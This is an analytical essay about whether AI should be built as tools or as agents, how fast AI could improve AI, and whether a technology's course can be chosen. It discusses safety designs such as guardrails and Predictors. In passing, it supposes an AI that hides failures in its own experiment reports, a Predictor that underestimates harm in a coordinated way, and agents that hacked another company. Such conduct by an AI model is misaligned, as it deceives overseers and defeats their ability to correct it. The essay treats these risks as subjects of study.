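Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to remove goals from the model itself. Yoshua Bengio is one of the most cited AI researchers and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. His proposed Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Ideally, it would weight each theory by how probable the data make it:

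P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the data support two theories of how a new antibiotic works. One has a 70% probability and implies a 2% risk of liver damage, and the other has a 30% probability and implies a 40% risk. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report a 2% risk, whereas a Scientist AI would report 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. The company would probably want more tests before giving the drug to anyone.

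Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to prevent goals from emerging. They would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world. They would also ask the system for predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it couldn't make a prediction come true by announcing it. To supervise an agent, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit people had set.

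For the antibiotic programme, it could explain why a molecule works, estimate its risks and suggest the experiment that would best distinguish between the two theories. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without a reward-trained agent, which answers part of Gwern's argument. The company would give up having the AI run the laboratory, along with any skills that a system can learn only by acting. But an engineer could easily wrap the system in a program that repeatedly queries it for the next experiment, runs that experiment automatically and returns the result.

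The 2025 paper was a research plan without equations. By June 2026 Bengio had a formal safety argument, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). It covers the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities. The training data gives the context of each statement, so that the model can distinguish "this paper claims the drug is safe" from "the drug is safe". To do serious damage despite a guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that few possible Predictors do this when training begins, and that training doesn't directly reward it.

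The risk depends heavily on whether the Predictor's errors are coordinated. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the Predictor has a one-in-ten chance of missing the harm at each step. If its errors are independent, the whole plan gets through once in ten billion attempts. If they share a cause, such as missing data on one class of toxin, it could get through once in ten. The proof assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare, and a critic would naturally challenge that assumption.

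The proof also doesn't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* (September 2026) describes such a system, in which an agent might propose a software patch and the Predictor would forecast the patch's consequences. Both would be subject to independent verification and operational controls. This system may be easier to sell than a replacement for agents, because customers could keep the agents they already use. To replace agents, Scientist AI would have to match frontier models' abilities at a reasonable cost, and a safety proof can't show that it would.

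### Restricting the combination

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) allows for powerful systems that lack at least one of his three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. In early 2025 he thought existing systems typically lacked at least one. Some were highly capable but narrow, some were general but needed constant oversight, and some were autonomous but limited in scope.

Under Aguirre's account, the antibiotic company could use an autonomous laboratory system that was brilliant at chemistry but could do nothing else, or a brilliant general adviser that couldn't act. It would give up having one system that chose the disease, designed the molecule, hired the laboratory and planned the trials. Putting the chemistry system in a loop would only produce another narrow agent. Putting the general adviser in a loop matters more, because it could immediately create the dangerous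 combination. Regulators would still have to decide how much autonomy counts as high.

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed something similar, which he called humanist superintelligence. It would surpass people in particular domains, such as medicine, but have limited autonomy and remain under human control. A medical version might outperform every pharmacologist on the antibiotic programme but miss useful ideas from outside medicine. A user could turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, as easily as with any other model, but that agent would have little skill in areas such as hacking.

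That protection works only if the model lacks the other skills. If a developer instructs a general model to discuss only medicine, a user may get around the instruction. Even a model with only medical skills could be dangerous, because the knowledge it uses to reject toxic molecules could help someone find them.

### What users gain from agents

OpenAI's research staff would give up a large share of their headcount to keep their coding agents, which is direct evidence of the pull towards agents. But these staff are not typical customers, since they are experts at checking code and work for a company that sells agents. A hospital might value the same agents much less.

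At the agents' success rate, human review can also use up much or all of the time they save. Suppose an agent attempts jobs that would each take a person three hours, and succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's agents did on two-to-four-hour tasks in October. It saves an average of about 1.4 hours per job before anyone checks the work. A half-hour check would use up more than a third of that saving, and a check of an hour and a half would take more time than the agent saved.

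At this success rate, few companies could do without the check, because more than half the results would be wrong. If agents succeeded 99% of the time, a half-hour check would use up only about a sixth of the saving, but reviewers would find a fault just once in 100 jobs. They would have trouble staying alert, and their managers would start to question whether the checks were worth paying for.

### The case against full autonomy

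In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of autonomy. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They accept autonomous AI in general but oppose full autonomy, which they define as level 3 without responsible human oversight.

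Adewumi and colleagues argue that models learn deception and prejudice from human data, that hidden behaviour may appear only after deployment, and that a system that can replace its assigned goal could threaten humanity. They want a permanent ban because some of these reasons will always apply.

Most businesses would lose very little under such a prohibition. The antibiotic company wants a system that adapts when an experiment fails, which is level 2. It has no use for one that abandons antibiotics for a goal of its own. But the boundary is blurry, because an agent with a broad goal sets many of its own sub-goals. Level 2 is also not always safe. Adewumi and colleagues consider autonomous weapons an existential threat even at that level if they lack responsible human oversight.

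Weapons may also lose the most effectiveness from restrictions, since a missile defence that waits for permission may respond too late. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and retain enough pilots to oversee its drones. He adds that by 2019 the Pentagon had moved in its papers from promising human control towards weapons that people could audit afterwards. Adewumi and colleagues discuss a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that its author doesn't explain whose laws would apply or how to check that the weapons obeyed them.

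Drexler responds by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and high-speed trading reward whoever reacts fastest, so competition will push people to let machines decide. Strategy usually takes months or years. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also offer leaders several excellent options, and leaders can approve rapid responses in advance. In the antibiotic programme, a robot could adjust the temperature of a reaction without asking anyone, while the board chose which disease to work on. The company would lose almost no time by leaving that choice to people, though the board could still end up approving whatever the AI recommended.

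### A necessity or a price

In the simplest terms, a company gains by keeping a human reviewer when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the review, including delay, *p* is the chance of a serious error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *L* is the loss the company would suffer. Suppose an unreviewed order for new molecules has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, a chemist would catch half of the dangerous orders, and an accident would cost the company $100,000. The review is worth $50 to the company. If the chemist's time costs $200, the company will save money by dropping it.

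Better AI strengthens the case for dropping the review, since errors become rarer and each hour of delay costs more. But *L* depends largely on the law. If the accident did $10 million of harm and the company had to pay for all of it, the same review would be worth $5,000. Aguirre's proposal would raise *L* for the most dangerous systems, those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken care. More limited systems would get safe harbours from this liability. Compute caps would limit capability directly.

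Governments can also require the review even when it is burdensome. Drexler notes that laws, regulations and institutional rules already require human oversight in parts of biomedical research, including clinical work. A company that keeps doctors in charge of its trials doesn't lose customers to a less careful rival if the rival has to do the same. Gwern himself accepts that regulation and fear of disaster might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

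So it seems to me that rules can change the incentive to turn assistants into agents, at least where someone can enforce them. No design considered here prevents a determined user from making an assistant into an agent by running it in a loop, and Karnofsky thought that stopping people from launching unsafe agents would take security measures. Drug discovery has convenient places for such measures. A law could require automated laboratories to refuse orders without a named person's approval, and a regulator can reject a trial that nobody supervised.

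Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us* calls the supposed inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". That seems right for agents in medicine, because the institutions that could make the choice already exist. AI research has fewer such institutions. An agent that runs experiments on a developer's own computers needs no outside laboratory or patients, and as the experiments get faster, human review takes up more of the total time. Karnofsky suggested that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. A developer could adopt that limit now, but it would progress more slowly than rivals that did not.

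## How fast AI could improve AI

The second premise is that agents will automate AI research, and that AI will then improve faster than people can correct it. Automation has begun, since AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and completes some research tasks at OpenAI. Whether AI improves that fast depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how long developers take between improvements.

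### Good's argument and the standard model

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Toby Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

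That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, the successor designs one that is 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each new machine is better than its designer, but none is ever 2.4 times as good as the first.

Economists usually model this with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

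Here *A* is AI's ability to do AI research, d*A*/d*t* is how fast that ability rises, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, *A* rises to infinity by a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and it appears on a chart as a vertical asymptote.

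Small differences in *r* matter enormously, but they take time to show. With *A* = 1 at the start and *k* = 1 a year:

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Vertical asymptote |

After one year, the three paths would be hardly distinguishable on existing measures of AI capability, but three years later they would be very different.

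Hardly anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord explains that people who use these models expect them to stop matching reality before the asymptote. The models could still be useful if they described a long stretch of growth better than an exponential did.

### Research labour and harder ideas

The value of *r* depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in which

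d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their total output by only 62%. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is above zero and the number of human researchers stays fixed, progress can't stay exponential.

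AI changes this because better AI means more researchers. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let *A* measure how efficiently it uses computing power. A fixed stock of chips *C* then supplies *C* × *A* units of research labour. Substituting that for *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

so *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. If *λ* is 0.7, a *β* of 0.5 gives the explosive column of the table, and a *β* of 0.9 gives the slowest one.

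Tom Davidson, who has modelled the loop with Daniel Eth, gave a simpler version in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, which together double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two finish it in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. An explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before.

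Davidson said image-recognition algorithms had been close to this borderline. Doubling their efficiency seemed to take slightly less than twice as much effort between 2014 and 2016 as it had between 2012 and 2014. He warned that the data were very noisy and might not apply to more general systems.

All this describes growth in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. Ord treats this growth as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But more labour of the same quality may not help with a problem that none of the researchers can solve.

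### The time between generations

These equations treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, train a model that uses it, and test and deploy that model before it can help with further research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

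Suppose the generation time is one year, and each generation adds the square of its own ability to the next:

*A*(next) = *A* + *A*²

Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first four years and reaches about 3.3 million after five. The continuous version of the same rule, with *r* = 2, reaches a vertical asymptote after one year. The yearly version has no such singularity. With a fixed generation time, no rule for the gain per generation can produce one, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

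Getting to infinity by some date means going round the loop infinitely many times before it. That is possible only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- Ability eventually passes every finite level as the generations continue.

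A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If they are 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the sum grows without limit and there is no singularity, no matter how much better each generation is than the last. If they shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, the sum is finite and there can be a singularity even when each generation adds less than the one before it.

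In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI takes over the research that produces each doubling. Computers that are twice as fast run the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the process reaches infinite speed after four years.

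Chip factories take time to build, so the doubling time could not keep halving forever. That limit would prevent a singularity, but growth would still be so fast that people would hardly notice the difference. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, making computers 32 times as fast in a little under four years. After that, speeds would double every month, or increase about 4,000-fold a year.

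Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better pre-training method takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they probably run out of improvements quickly. He suggests that growth could start exponentially at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, continue as a much faster exponential, and then level off.

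His theorem is a good reason to doubt forecasts of literally explosive growth, but it doesn't rule out progress too fast for people to keep up with. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old speed.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion about delay from a different model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of a disease:

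*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

where *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is 0.5, a gain worth one unit produces half a unit in the next cycle, then a quarter, and the total effect levels off at two. If *R* is above 1, each cycle returns more than the last.

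Even then, the length of the cycle limits how fast the effect can grow. If *R* is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 44% a year, however many chips and researchers the developer adds. If a cycle takes one month, it could grow almost ninefold a year.

### What could slow the loop

More AI labour speeds up research only where labour is what holds it back. If AI makes a share *p* of the research process *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

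1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast, a relationship engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose thinking and coding take up 60% of a project and waiting for experiments takes up 40%. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, the project finishes only about two and a half times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this law itself, when human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

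Davidson considers limited computing power for experiments the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration. Developers learn which ideas work by training models, and a million AIs doing research would have to share the chips available for that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and the final training of released models about 10%.

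The usual reply is that researchers waste a lot of this computing power. Automated researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, watch every run and stop it once the answer was clear, and analyse the results more thoroughly. In the example above, halving the time spent on experiments would raise the overall speed-up from about 2.5 times to nearly 5 times. Davidson adds that developing better prompting, fine-tuning and tools often doesn't require large experiments, and that one such improvement can raise performance in its domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. It remains uncertain whether AI labour can replace experiments on the necessary scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this, and it was inconclusive.

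Retraining causes another delay, since many new ideas help only once a developer has trained a model from scratch. Developers can partly reduce this delay by training for less time. If new algorithms make training 10,000 times as efficient and a full run takes three months, Davidson calculates that a developer who stops after one month still gets a 3,333-fold improvement and can start the next generation two months sooner. This works only while efficiency is improving very fast. At today's pace, cutting a run to a third of its length would sacrifice about a year of algorithmic progress.

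A shortage of chips is harder to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic advances mainly help large models, with training efficiency improving by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and only 1.5 times at small scale. In the extreme version of their model, capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect until the developer gets more chips.

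Revenue from more capable AI would, however, fund more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does a knowledge worker's job, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. Such returns would attract heavy investment in chip production, and AI workers could help expand it. This loop seems plausible, but it depends on factories and power stations, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. It could sustain progress for years without making any particular month dangerous.

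AI learns most easily where a program can check its answers, so the available data may determine which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own development, so it could get dramatically better at making training efficient while improving slowly at running a hospital. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in every ability. But some dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software, are also easy to test, so they might improve quickly too. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

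AI may also get stuck on particular research tasks. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay from the early days of GPT-4, points out that automating half of all research tasks is loosely equivalent to doubling the staff, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many. The gain is largest when the last tasks are automated, so a few tasks that AI can't do can prevent most of it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that if two steps of an algorithm each use half the computing power, perfecting one of them can cut the total by at most half. They expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts that fade once the easy component has improved.

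Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that these frictions will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that adding more agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste, which in Jones's model means a low *λ*. Developers who run hundreds of agents could test this by checking how often the agents duplicate one another's work.

Each bottleneck is plausible, and an acceleration could hit several at once. But two METR researchers who worked on the economic models wrote in a July note (METR, 2026) that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It would be just as premature to assume that automated researchers will get around every bottleneck.

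### What developers have measured

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says it doesn't yet have. Others use it for any AI contribution to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and define self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. A company could reach this point while people still did some of the research. It could also automate all its research and still fall short, if ideas got harder to find fast enough.

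Most published measurements cover automation. They come largely from the developers, although the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and Cunningham and colleagues have collected many of them.

| Measurement | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates, with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as productive | Probably too high, according to Cunningham and colleagues |
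| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Research decisions, Claude against human researchers | Claude better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Covers choices within research, not whole projects |
| An open problem in AI safety, with five to seven days to work on it | 97% improvement by Claude, 23% by two researchers | One problem and two people |
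| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | Measures what goes in, not what comes out |

The trend is clearly upwards, but the size of the gains is hard to interpret. An engineer who writes eight times as much code may use the extra code for tools she would previously have done without. Cunningham and colleagues also report that results vary widely across AI research tasks. Models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. That fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents handled monitoring far better than some kinds of coding.

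None of these measurements shows how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of its strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that tripling research inputs triples the efficiency of algorithms, since both had been growing about threefold a year. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must increase it by roughly 15%.

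To estimate the actual increase, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and used Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold increase for the end. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The true figure may be even lower, because engineers' work is only one input to research.

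This is the best published estimate of the loop's strength, but it is sensitive to its assumptions. It averages over 16 points, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent increase would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it using a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, but they also list an estimate of tenfold that includes training after pre-training. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. They call their calibration very rough and note that companies publish almost nothing on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

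Measuring the speed of progress won't settle the matter either. The Institute for Progress reported that Epoch's index still showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, whereas METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Burtsev shows that fast progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices. An *R* of 0.5 would eventually double the speed of progress, but an *R* above 1 could also look like a doubling in its early stages.

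Measuring a single company may also mislead, because developers learn from one another. Suppose that in Burtsev's model two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on enough of its improvements to add 0.5 to the other's *R*. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, with an *R* of 1.2.

Ord shows that no measurement over a short period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether growth ends in one depends on the whole future course of the loop. He thinks researchers should also track how the strength of the loop is changing and how far the generation time could fall.

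Naam finds that the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete reliably have grown longer only slowly, which is a reason to doubt that full automation is close. Fist and Khan report that METR's simple forecasting model predicts AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. It is also unclear how much faster progress would become. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that automated researchers will make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In August 2025, METR asked about a smaller speedup, a tripling in the growth of effective compute by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

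### When progress outruns correction

To correct a fault, people have to notice it, find the cause, fix it and check that the fix works. Progress outruns them when the next generation of AI arrives before they have finished, especially if the faulty model helped to build it. The number of new generations that arrive in the meantime is roughly

correction time / generation time

Suppose a model hides some of its failures when it reports on its own experiments, and a developer needs 60 days to discover and fix the problem. If a new generation arrives every six months, the developer can finish before the next model is ready. If one arrives every month, two more generations will have been built partly on misleading results by then. If one arrives every week, there will have been eight, and the developer may no longer be able to tell which results to trust.

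If each generation initially takes six months and a correction takes 60 days, the developer can keep up until development accelerates threefold, assuming the acceleration comes entirely from shorter generations. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would leave the developer about a month to spare. A tenfold acceleration would cut the generation time to 18 days, and three more generations would arrive before the fix. A developer could therefore lose the ability to correct its AI systems at a speed far below any in the models of explosive growth, even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI never became self-sustaining.

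Acceleration can also come from larger improvements in each generation. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 20% in 60 days. If progress is ten times as fast, it rises sixfold in the same period. The developer would have more time between models, but its tests for the old model might miss what the new one could do. Ord warns that such jumps would deprive society of the chance to learn from AI of intermediate power.

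AI may also speed up correction. If it made finding and fixing faults ten times as fast, a tenfold acceleration in research wouldn't make correction fall further behind. This is most realistic in cybersecurity, where developers can use a new model to find and patch flaws before attackers get access to it. It is much less realistic in biology. Fist and Khan point out that people may not be able to develop or distribute defences against an engineered virus in time, and AI can't patch human bodies the way it patches software.

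How fast is too fast therefore depends on who has to respond. A developer that can retrain a model in a few weeks could cope with a threefold acceleration that would overwhelm a regulator. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law is already several generations behind, and can keep up only by writing rules that cover future models. Mandatory waiting periods would lengthen the generation time, and faster human review would shorten the correction time. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would show how long people have to respond.

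## Whether a technology's course can be chosen

A mandatory wait between generations of AI would help only if people could impose one and keep it in place. Some people doubt that this is possible because they think superintelligence will come whatever anyone decides. They may mean any of three claims about technology, which differ greatly in how much choice they leave.

### Three versions of inevitability

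Strong technological determinists believe that technology develops by its own logic. In their account, each invention makes the next one possible, somebody then invents it, and people's preferences don't affect what they build or when. The best evidence for this is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time without either of them.

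But many inventions came long after people could have made them. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* mentions semaphore networks and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. Engineers of Babbage's time could probably have built the calculator, but nobody came close to completing it until 1991. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If technology developed regardless of people's choices, serious work on such a valuable drug should not have taken 11 years to begin.

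The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with helicopters arriving about four centuries after Leonardo da Vinci imagined a flying machine with a rotating screw. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because someone might still build whatever nobody has built so far.

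Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities rather than designs. If people eventually obtain superhuman ability at drug discovery, the conjecture would be equally true whether they got it from an autonomous agent or from an adviser that never acts.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe bases a third version on military and economic competition. Societies may choose different technologies, but those that choose weaker ones lose wars or markets, or copy their rivals to avoid losing. The survivors come to use similar technologies even if most of their people would have preferred something else. Japan's rulers closed the country to most foreign trade in the 1630s and kept it closed for two centuries, during which it fell behind in military technology. American warships forced Japan to open in the 1850s, and it then industrialised rapidly.

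*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, applies similar reasoning to AI. A chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster decisions, or a commander whose enemy does, will hand over more and more control to AI because refusing would put them at too great a disadvantage.

If strong determinism were true, steering would be impossible. Under the completion conjecture, people can change the timing and order of technologies, and often their design. Under selection by competition, people can make any choice that doesn't put them at a disadvantage, and they can also set rules that bind every competitor. When the American government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, no carmaker could undercut the others by leaving them out. Selection can also take a long time when competitors are far apart, as Japan's example shows. AI developers are much closer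 together, and how strongly they push one another depends on the game theory of races.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so, because a voter or an engineer who thinks it is coming anyway has little reason to oppose it. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to see some technologies as unavoidable, and extends the analysis to the slogan "permissionless innovation".

### Changing the order

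Even if every technology arrives in the end, a dangerous one does less harm if the defence against it comes first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. *Differential technological development* points out that the principle is compatible with plausible forms of determinism, including the completion conjecture.

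Suppose an AI that can break into most computer systems will arrive in ten years, and an AI that can repair those systems will arrive in twelve. Attackers would then have two years with little to stop them. If governments delay the first by a year and fund the second well enough to bring it forward by a year, both will arrive in year 11 and attackers will not have those two years. Both technologies will still exist by year 12, as they would have without government action.

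Sandberg describes three ways one technology can make another less harmful. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. A defensive technology protects people from it, and a substitute replaces it. He also imagines past technologies arriving in a better order. If people had developed vaccines before crossing oceans, the New World might have escaped its worst epidemics.

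Under this principle, developers would build tools that monitor a model's reasoning before building agents that work unsupervised for weeks. This wouldn't require anyone to decide whether such agents should ever exist. But the same research can advance both safety and capabilities. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. Similarly, an AI that repairs software flaws has to find them first, which is most of what an attacker needs.

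### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923. Public health experts objected within a few years, but the evidence that convinced governments took decades to collect, and by then engines and refineries had been designed around lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

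The step from assistants to agents followed a similar course, but much faster. A ban on general-purpose agents would have disrupted very little in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new and almost no business used agents. People had debated tool AI for ten years by then, but they could hardly have specified which agents to ban, since few expected agents to be chatbots running in a loop. By late 2026 the dangers were much clearer, because OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, but AI developers already depended on agents for much of their own coding.

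Fast progress makes the dilemma worse. If a technology's effects take two years to show and people take five years to become dependent on it, they have three years to act on what they know. If they become dependent within a year, they have no time to act, because they already depend on the technology when its effects show.

Programmers rely heavily on agents, but most hospitals and courts don't yet, so a rule for medical agents could draw on what programmers have learnt without disrupting much medical work. Some rules are also much less disruptive than a ban, because a company can keep records of what its agents do, or require a person to approve certain actions, and still use the agents.

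Collingridge advised favouring choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. A hospital that adopted an agent to review scans could follow this advice by keeping enough radiologists to review them without it. Paying those radiologists would use up part of the savings from the agent, so a hospital under financial pressure would be tempted to keep fewer.

The dilemma is weakest when people can see the harm in advance. Countries agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before anyone had used them in battle. Sandberg reports that interest in such weapons appears low, although some countries have developed lasers that dazzle instead. The effects of general-purpose agents are much harder to predict than those of a blinding laser.

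### When people have held back

History offers many cases of restraint, and they vary widely in how well they worked.

| Case | What people restrained | How long | Cost | Who could check | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some gene-splicing experiments | Moratorium from July 1974 to February 1975, then strict guidelines that loosened within a few years | Months of delay and special laboratories | Universities and research funders | Safer experiments and weakened bacteria |
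| Human germline editing | Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | National bans since the 1990s, with a known breach in China in 2018 | Possible prevention of some inherited diseases | Medical regulators and hospitals | Embryo screening, for most couples at risk |
| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 | Small for states with other powerful weapons | No international inspectors | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
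| Nuclear weapons | Spread to more states | Since 1970; nine states now have them | Decades of diplomacy, inspections and some military action | International inspectors | Protection by an ally |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Production and use | Since 1987 | Billions of dollars for new chemicals and equipment | Governments, and scientists who sample the air | Yes, within a few years |
| Supersonic airliners | Supersonic passenger flights over land | US ban from 1973; a 2025 presidential order directed its repeal | Longer flights and lost aircraft sales | Anyone who heard the boom | Ordinary jets |

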